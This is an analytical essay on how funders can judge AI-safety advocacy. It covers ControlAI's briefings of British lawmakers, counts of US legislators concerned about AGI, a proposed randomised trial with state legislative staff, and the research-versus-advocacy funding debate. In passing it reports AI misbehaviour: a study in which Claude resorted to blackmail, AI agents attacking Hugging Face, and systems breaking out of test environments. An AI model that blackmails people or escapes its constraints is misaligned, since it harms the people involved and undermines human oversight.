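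If the 48.5 per cent covers the whole campaign, ControlAI became much more successful in its second year. Roughly 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, so about 55 of the next 90, or 60 per cent, must have signed too. Better briefings could explain this. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80 per cent of a pitch the same and using the rest to try new arguments. But by then ControlAI could also show lawmakers a longer list of colleagues who had signed, some supporters had introduced it to other parliamentarians, and AI was in the news far more.

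Neither rate includes the lawmakers who ignored or declined an invitation. If one in five of those invited agreed to meet, a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent among those briefed would be about 10 per cent of those invited. García Martínez looked for parliamentarians who were interested in AI before cold emailing more widely, so some of the early supporters may have needed little persuasion.

Signing carries some political risk, since constituents, journalists and party managers can all see who signed. lgonza rates it as a bigger commitment than signing an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition. But the statement commits its signatories to less than ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence might suggest.

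The statement opens by reporting that scientists and company heads warned in 2023 that AI could cause extinction, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It ends with the claim that Britain can benefit from AI and manage the risks if it keeps a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could endorse that claim out of loyalty, and an opposition MP could do so to complain about a broken promise. Only the middle, which calls superintelligent AI a threat to security, commits the signatory to a view of the danger.

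A signature is therefore good evidence that a lawmaker takes the subject seriously enough to be publicly associated with it, but weaker evidence that they think AI could cause extinction. It took more commitment to co-sponsor NC12, the amendment on emergency shutdowns, or to join the 70 or more MPs and peers who asked the prime minister in September 2026 to support a ban on superintelligence.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Some of the lawmakers who signed might have taken a public position on AI anyway, especially after the events of 2026. To find out how many, ControlAI could list 200 lawmakers it has never contacted and choose at random which 100 to approach this year and which 100 next year. It wouldn't have to turn anyone away, and it can't reach everyone at once anyway because it has only about three people working on briefings in Britain.

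The comparison would have to use actions open to both groups, such as speeches and written questions about losing control of AI, because lawmakers on the waiting list can't sign a statement they haven't been shown. It should also count everyone in the first 100, including those who never replied. Leaving them out would bring back the problem that lawmakers who agree to a meeting may differ from those who don't.

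### Counting concerned legislators

Counting the politicians who talk about AI's dangers may show whether a legislature is changing its mind. The number was roughly 20 in one count of the US Congress and 40 in a later one, which seems to show rapid change.

The lower figure comes from a survey in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. It also scored their concern about risks to humanity and their focus on competition with China. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members.

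The person who ran the survey checked the quotations in the write-up and some of the scores, but warned that the scores were noisy. Some of the evidence is thin, such as Representative Eric Burlison's remark that AI will probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which plenty of people who have never thought about AGI would also say. About a third of the 21 members on the list worried mainly about losing a race with China, so even a perfect count of members who take AGI seriously would overstate how many fear losing control of it.

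*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count of 40 current members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The count comes from a tracker by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Members can discuss a danger without believing in it. Segerie counts only about three who actively push for safety even when doing so hurts them.

A House hearing in June 2025 shows how much the choice of rule matters. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* highlights seven members' contributions, but only three are on the survey's list. The missing four include Dusty Johnson, who responded to testimony about superintelligence by saying that anyone who felt no urgency was "not paying attention", and Neal Dunn, who asked about an experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail. A list of everyone who has discussed loss of control could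 easily include both. If the survey had used the tracker's rule, its total would probably have been higher and the apparent rise smaller.

Putting 20 and 40 on the same graph therefore compares two ways of counting. The tracker's reported growth rate also doesn't fit its own counts. Segerie writes that its count rose from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubled roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, the count would have grown about 150-fold over the 40 months or so to mid-2026, so to reach 40 members it would have had to start with less than one. Growth from five members to 40 takes three doublings, or one about every 13 months. The 5.5-month figure must describe a shorter period or a different quantity.

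A count of members of Congress who have ever discussed a subject also rarely falls, because someone who mentioned AGI once in 2023 and lost interest stays on the list until they leave. It would be better to apply the same rule to dated statements from every year and report how many members raised the subject each year, along with how many spoke about AI at all. More talk about AI will produce more talk about its dangers even if opinions stay the same. The survey cost only a few hundred dollars, so a group could afford to do this and pay people to check a sample of the results.

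Even a reliable trend wouldn't show what caused it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified at the June 2025 hearing, and Representative Jill Tokuda began her question about superintelligence with his testimony, so the network helps to create the discussions that its tracker counts. Dunn's question suggests that research on AI models can reach a hearing too. But thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that the committee's senior Democrat opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, so some of the discussion draws on sources other than think tanks.

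New models have also had an effect. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* credits news of Anthropic's Mythos model with getting the attention of a Congress that had paid little attention to AI since the Senate's closed-door briefings of 2023. Anthropic had said the model was too powerful for public release. The same news could also explain the count of 40 that Segerie cited by early July 2026.

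The incidents later that summer came too late to affect that figure but will affect the next one. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Rep. Whitesides's office cited AI systems that "break out of their testing environments" when it argued that the government needs to track what companies develop internally. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September a bipartisan group of three senators was negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about human extinction. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for national safety rules.

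Such counts can also miss the largest changes. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He was already on the survey's list, so his call would not have changed the total.

### A trial with legislative staff

A randomised trial could separate a report's effect from the effect of this news. It would have to start before publication, because otherwise the comparison group might hear about the report elsewhere. State legislatures are a better setting than Congress, which has only 535 voting members and so would give a small sample. Schiff and Schiff have already emailed more than 7,300 state offices about AI.

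One staff member in each office would first answer a short questionnaire on several subjects, so that AI doesn't stand out. On AI, the staff member should give numerical estimates, such as the chance that a company loses control of an AI system within ten years, and opinions on specific policies. A polling company should send the questionnaire, since people may give a report's authors the answers the authors seem to want.

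The researchers would then randomly choose half of the offices to receive the report. The other half would get an equally long report on a different AI subject, such as the cost of data centres, so that both groups receive the same amount of attention. No office should be split between the groups, because colleagues talk to each other, as the Brazilian mayors and their tax officials evidently did.

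All the staff would answer the same questions a week later and again after six months. At six months, those who received the report would also explain its main claim in their own words. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are reluctant to speak about a message they can't easily recall or repeat, so a staff member who has forgotten the argument is unlikely to pass it on.

To make offices choose between subjects, the organisers could offer each one an hour with an expert on one of five, including loss of control of AI. An office that picks AI gives up an hour on another subject, such as housing or water. Legislative records would show which offices later raised loss of control in hearings or sponsored bills on it, without relying on anyone's answers.

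The number of offices the trial needs depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. They would need about 390 offices in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to the 58th percentile of opinion. Asking the same questions beforehand would cut that to about 250 in each group, if the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6. If a fifth of the offices then dropped out, the trial would have to start with about 630 in total, or 9 per cent of the number that Schiff and Schiff emailed.

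Getting officials to take part is possible but not easy. Masset and colleagues recruited only about 1 per cent of the people they emailed for their experiment. Vivalt and Coville recruited 10 per cent of the past workshop participants they contacted, who already had a connection to the organisers. A well-known university or an association of state legislators would probably get a better response than a campaign group. Officials do answer surveys about AI. The Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

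Detecting a shift as small as the canvassers' 0.08 would take almost 4,000 offices, more than half of the total. The report could therefore have had an effect of that size even if the smaller trial found none. The organisers should publish the design in advance and commit to releasing the results whatever they are, since a campaign group has a reason to hide a failure.

Many staff who receive the report won't read it. The researchers should still compare everyone who received it with everyone who didn't, because those who choose to read it are likely to be the most interested. They can then estimate the effect on readers by dividing the overall difference by the share of recipients who read it, provided the report had no effect on anyone else. If beliefs in the two groups differ by 2 points on average and 40 per cent of recipients read the report, the average effect on readers is about 5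 points.

AI tools make it harder to tell who has read a report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that congressional staff use chatbots to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. In the Penta Group's survey, 27 per cent of policymakers said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. An aide who reads a chatbot's five-line summary learns something different from one who reads the report's evidence, so the follow-up should ask how people read the report and include a question about a detail that most summaries would omit. With enough offices, the researchers could send a third group only the summary and test whether the other 60 pages have any additional effect.

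## Deciding what to fund

A foundation with $500,000 for AI policy could pay for a long report or for people to brief lawmakers. Either way, it may not know afterwards whether the money made a difference, because major laws rarely pass and many organisations work on each one.

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns that used similar methods. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media work and coalitions, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions campaigned for more than a decade, with an Oscar-winning film and the backing of large companies, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think luck may explain most of the difference.

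If luck matters that much, a funder can learn little about an organisation from a single result. Suppose a skilled group has a 15 per cent chance of getting its law passed and a weak group has a 5 per cent chance, and a funder thinks a new grantee is equally likely to be either. If the campaign fails, the chance that the group is skilled falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. A victory would raise it to 75 per cent, but even skilled groups seldom win.

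Many funders therefore ask for interim goals, such as a certain number of co-sponsors for a bill. Teles and Schmitt distrust these goals too. A modest law can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and an early success can alert opponents. Tactics also lose their effect. Flooding Congress with phone calls once demonstrated public support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it.

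### Judging organisations

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should evaluate advocates rather than individual acts of advocacy. A good organisation understands its opponents, changes course when it needs to and has the attention of influential people. Grant officers can recognise one only if they know the field well. Staff at many conservative foundations spent much of their time reading their grantees' work instead of asking for long reports about it. A funder can also ask people in the field whom they listen to, though rivalry or friendship may bias their answers.

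They also recommend spreading money across different approaches and judging the grants together over as long a period as possible. If ten independent grants each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A longer period also shows whether a victory lasts. Airline deregulation survived strong opposition, but the tax reform Congress passed in 1986 unravelled over the following years.

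Outsiders can't check expert judgement, and a grant officer who relies on reputation may keep funding friends. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a more structured method, which scores each project on nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions. A score for timing is still an opinion, but a funder who writes it down can later compare it with what happened.

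### How AI funders choose

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six considerations: how the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, the applicant's track record, their strategic judgement, what could go wrong, whether the budget was reasonable, and scale. First grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants who wanted unrestricted money faced a higher standard, but even they did not have to prove that they had ever changed a policy.

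The request leaned towards research. Five of its six subject areas were about developing policies, legal frameworks or technical tools, and the sixth was about strategic analysis. It had separate categories for research projects and training programmes, but a group wanting to brief lawmakers would have had to apply under "other projects" or ask for general support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on a panel, which had twelve recommenders in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each recommender estimated how much good each extra sum of money would do at each organisation. In an earlier round, the fund used an algorithm that let recommenders take turns allocating money according to their estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

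An invented example shows why the estimates cover extra money rather than whole organisations. A recommender might score the first $100,000 for a small lobbying group at 10 points, the second at 6 and the third at 2, and every $100,000 for a research institute at 5. With $400,000 to allocate, the recommender would give each organisation $200,000, because the lobbying group is the better use of the first $200,000 but would struggle to spend more well.

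The fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, nearly all of it as general support, so it was mostly choosing organisations to back, as Teles and Schmitt advise. Its published table shows where the recommenders' choices differed. The AI Futures Project got $2.04 million, of which $1.53 million came from the six main recommenders and none from the three who specialised in fairness. GovAI got $318,000 from the fairness group and nothing from the main group. The recommenders may have had different priorities, or some may have left GovAI to colleagues who were already supporting it.

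Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and supported American policy advocacy in 2025, is harder to assess from outside because it sends reports on its private funds directly to donors and doesn't publish most of its grants. This discretion can protect a lobbying group from its opponents, but it also prevents others from learning which grants failed.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

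The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it had run out of money, despite having plenty to report to funders. It spent two years lobbying Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system for advanced AI. It held at least 406 meetings with congressional staff and endorsed about a dozen bills. In three cases, congressional offices accepted its changes to draft legislation, and one of those changes gave a safety office more powers.

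The accepted changes are the best evidence in that record because a funder can check them by comparing the drafts. The number of meetings mostly measures effort. Even a former employee who thinks the group did valuable work says nobody really knows what it achieved.

That former employee gives several reasons for the closure. The group hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two of its founding team early after disagreements about its direction. Funders also set a very high bar for advocacy, partly because they fear it can backfire. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie calls the group's strategy sound and its numbers impressive, and says he doesn't know why it failed to get funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did support it more than once. Without knowing the other funders' reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they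 were rejecting this group or advocacy in general.

### ControlAI and other campaigns

Funders can judge a grantee's numbers better by comparing them with those of similar groups. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British campaign with eight others and concluded that funding it further would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They disclose that they both belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI supplied their data on the campaign and had a chance to comment on a draft.

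They think the closest comparison is probably Zero Hour, a small organisation that has sought parliamentarians' support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The table also includes the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which campaigned for a climate law. The last two columns are calculated from lgonza's figures, and the final one counts only staff who worked on Parliament.

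| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Supporters per year | Supporters per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it isn't clear that it made better use of its staff. Its three or so parliamentary staff worked about four staff-years over 16 months, gaining about 31 supporters per staff-year. Zero Hour had one or two parliamentary staff, so it gained about 45 supporters per staff-year if it had one and about 22 if it had two. The two campaigns' rates per staff-year would be equal if Zero Hour had an average of 1.4.

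The comparison also depends on which supporters and workers it counts. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's supporters sat at Westminster. Counting only Westminster supporters lowers ControlAI's figure to about 23 per staff-year, although some of its staff time went on the other legislatures. Counting everyone who worked for each organisation gives ControlAI six to ten supporters per person per year and Zero Hour three. But most of Zero Hour's 15 or so people were volunteers, and many of ControlAI's staff also had other work.

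ControlAI had a harder start. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a Climate Change Act, set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, and it had more than 75,000 registered supporters to press MPs. ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts and a subject that few politicians had discussed. But the table compares ControlAI's first 16 months with more than five years of Zero Hour's work. If campaigns tend to recruit the most willing people first, ControlAI's rate will fall. A fairer comparison would use Zero Hour's first 16 months.

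Other campaigns gained MPs as fast as ControlAI or faster. The People's Pledge persuaded 87 MPs in a year, compared with ControlAI's rate of about 35 a year, but it had a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask gained even more MPs per year, although those MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion.

A funder who ranked the campaigns by supporters per staff-year would have put The Big Ask last, yet it has the clearest success in law. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, the first national law in the world to set binding climate targets.

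lgonza's assessment doesn't compare the campaigns' budgets either, so it can't establish which was the most cost-effective. Better evidence may come from other countries. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. If an organisation with no links to ControlAI got similar results with the same method, a funder could be more confident that the method works and that ControlAI's success doesn't depend on a few talented people.

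### The cost of reaching an audience

Cost per reader or viewer is easier to calculate. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare video makers in the way that charity evaluators compare health programmes. They started with the minutes people spent watching and adjusted them for quality:

Quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

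The audience score is 1 for an average person and higher for someone with more influence. The fidelity score covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with videos by Robert Miles, who is well known for explaining AI safety. The message score is 1 if the video says exactly what the funder wants to tell people and −1 if it says the opposite, with other videos in between. Chen and Abramovitch then divided the total by the cost, including the value of unpaid work.

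Good channels achieved 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about eight. Chen and Abramovitch left the cost of making the video out of the last two figures, so professional video makers look like good value even if their scores are several times too high.

The ranking of the channels is much less reliable. The study gave one creator's short videos 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He calculated 389, and replied that the study had underestimated his viewing figures by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. Abramovitch accepted that the data could contain mistakes but defended the cost estimate because it included weeks that the creator worked without pay. Since the two results for this channel differ by a factor of about 20, a funder shouldn't use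 the scores to choose between channels that differ by a factor of two.

The quality scores can matter even more than the data. The 80,000 Hours film about *AI 2027* cost about $126,000, including staff time. If one funder thinks an hour spent watching it is worth a third of an hour spent reading, and another thinks it is worth a 300th, the first would count 100 times as much benefit from the same spending.

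Funders who want viewers to act could pay for actions taken instead of time watched. A video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations urged people to email their representatives about AI, and viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and a bigger channel drew 1.4 million views but seems to have produced far fewer emails. Emails are also only a step towards winning politicians' support. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures from parliamentarians. At that rate, 2,000 emails would bring in one or two.

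A similar calculation can compare reports with briefings. ControlAI's parliamentary staff held about 160 meetings in four staff-years, or 40 per staff-year. If a staff-year costs $120,000, a figure chosen for illustration, each meeting costs $3,000. A $150,000 report would cost the same per person if 50 decision makers read it. If a briefing is five times as likely as a report to change a decision maker's mind, the report would need 250 of them to read it to be equally cost-effective. Most reports don't find a large audience in government, but one that does can be excellent value because extra readers cost almost nothing.

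### Too many researchers?

Some advocates think that funders have the balance between research and advocacy badly wrong. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, made the case in 2025. His argument has five steps:

1. American AI governance has 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.
2. AI companies have strong incentives to release dangerous systems, and changing those incentives takes political action more than new knowledge.
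3. Research therefore helps mainly by making advocates more effective.
4. Support work pays only when the central team is large. A surveyor is useful to 1,000 builders but wasted on two.
5. Funders should therefore move money and people from research to advocacy.

Green-Lowe counted staff from public websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted them mostly by job title. He left out Epoch AI's 22 staff, government employees, most professors and the ten people at his own group. Nobody can check the ratio properly without his list, which he didn't publish because some organisations prefer a low profile. He offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

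Job titles are only a rough guide to who does advocacy, since a researcher who spends a day a week briefing officials still counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe adjusts for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional advocate. Even with that adjustment, there are almost three researchers for every advocate.

The argument about support work is stronger than the count. If each researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more productive, then with 56 advocates and 200 researchers, another researcher adds about 0.56 times the output of an unaided advocate. Another advocate adds about three times the output of an unaided one. On these assumptions, hiring a researcher is the better choice only if advocates already outnumber researchers by more than 100. If each researcher raised productivity by 10 per cent, the gap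 would still have to be more than ten.

But this arithmetic leaves out research that reaches officials directly, as when GovAI's staff advised the European Commission on the AI Act. It also depends on researchers producing work that advocates can use. Green-Lowe doubts that they do, and thinks most of the field's papers are too general. He would have 10 or 20 per cent of the field drafting specific laws and standards, and far fewer people writing overviews of risks or commenting on proposals nobody has drafted.

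Green-Lowe also had a stake in the conclusion, because more money for advocacy could have saved the Center for AI Policy. Most of the big AI safety funders had refused to support the center, and he expected its staff to need new jobs soon.

Segerie revived the argument in 2026, using Green-Lowe's ratio rather than a new count. He suggests that the field should have one to three advocates for every researcher. On the 2025 figures, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to reach equal numbers, and about 138, or two-thirds of all researchers, to reach three advocates per researcher. Segerie, whose own organisation would benefit, also asks funders to stop treating a second group with the same message as a waste.

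Restrictions on giving may contribute to the imbalance, along with funders' preferences. American donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't give to such groups at all. By one rough estimate, direct advocacy gets about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 per cent, though the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. The $800 million includes technical research, so this estimate is consistent with advocates making up a much larger share of governance staff.

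### The case for research

Research can earn the credibility that advocates later rely on. Most of the effort behind *AI 2027* went into research, which probably helped the scenario reach people as senior as Vice President Vance. ControlAI opens its briefings with a warning signed by scientists whose authority comes from decades of research. Segerie himself uses Anthropic's blackmail study in every presentation he gives to policymakers.

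Green-Lowe answers that most research, unlike *AI 2027*, doesn't come with a document written to persuade. He also thinks each new famous supporter helps less than the last, so the first great computer scientist to back a policy can transform a campaign, while the tenth adds little. These are good reasons to change what researchers produce but weaker reasons to have fewer researchers, because nobody can know in advance which project will be the next *AI 2027* or the next blackmail study.

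Clumsy advocacy may also do lasting damage. Some people in the field think that working with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order was enough to turn Republicans against AI regulation. Green-Lowe thinks Republican opposition was weaker than that, and he made a rule of insisting on sponsors from both parties. By mid-2026, almost as many Republicans as Democrats in Congress had spoken publicly about human-level AI or losing control of it, so any damage doesn't seem to have been permanent.

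Bad laws can also last, since Congress seldom repeals laws. The policy writer Dean Ball prefers light regulation partly for this reason. Segerie replies that the disagreement is really about how dangerous AI is. He assumes roughly even odds of an AI takeover, which make delay look far worse than a flawed law. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably wait for better evidence. A clause that makes a law expire unless Congress renews it would address some of Ball's concern.

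Raising the alarm can speed up AI development. Segerie cites Richard Ngo's warning that when advocates have no concrete proposal, the people they alarm may start AI companies of their own, as OpenAI's founders did. Segerie replies that advocates now have specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice for AI companies. This also supports the case for research, because somebody had to work out those requests.

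The case for moving some money to advocacy is good, but a funder can't work out how much from the 3.6 figure. A shortage of skilled advocates may limit this work more than a shortage of money. Most people in these jobs have at least ten years' experience, and a good researcher may be a poor lobbyist. A cheaper step is to pay researchers to promote their own work. Green-Lowe suggests that someone who has spent four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours getting it to someone with the power to act on it. A funder could require this in every research grant and add 5 per cent to pay for it.

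### How much credit to assume

The estimated value of a policy grant depends heavily on attribution, the share of a change that a funder credits to one organisation. In an invented example, a funder is considering a $500,000 grant to a group that wants a law passed. The funder thinks the law would be worth $20 million and has a 10 per cent chance of passing if the group gets the money.

| Attribution to the group | Credit if the law passes | Expected value of the grant | Value per dollar |
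|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | $1 million | $2.00 |
| 25% | $5 million | $500,000 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | $0.40 |
| 5% | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.20 |

The grant is worth twice its cost if the group deserves half the credit for the law, and a fifth of its cost if the group deserves a twentieth. Half the credit means that the law would have had a 5 per cent chance without the grant, instead of 10 per cent, and a twentieth means that it would have had a 9.5 per cent chance. No evaluation of a single law could distinguish a 9.5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one. Even ControlAI's well-documented work on amendment NC12 is consistent with a wide range of figures for its share of the credit.

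Before making a grant, the funder should write down what share of any policy change it expects to credit to the grant, and what evidence would change that estimate. If the grant is worthwhile only when that share is at least 50 per cent, the funder needs a good reason to believe that almost nobody else could have done the work. An error in the estimate that affects every advocacy grant equally won't change how they rank against each other, but it can make all of them look better or worse than technical research.

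Assessing each group's effect separately can also go wrong when several groups deliver the same message. Suppose a minister will act after hearing a warning from any three organisations, and a foundation funds ten that all deliver it. If any one of them had stayed silent, the other nine would have been enough, so each group's counterfactual effect is zero. A foundation that assessed them one at a time could stop funding all ten, and the minister would not hear the warning.
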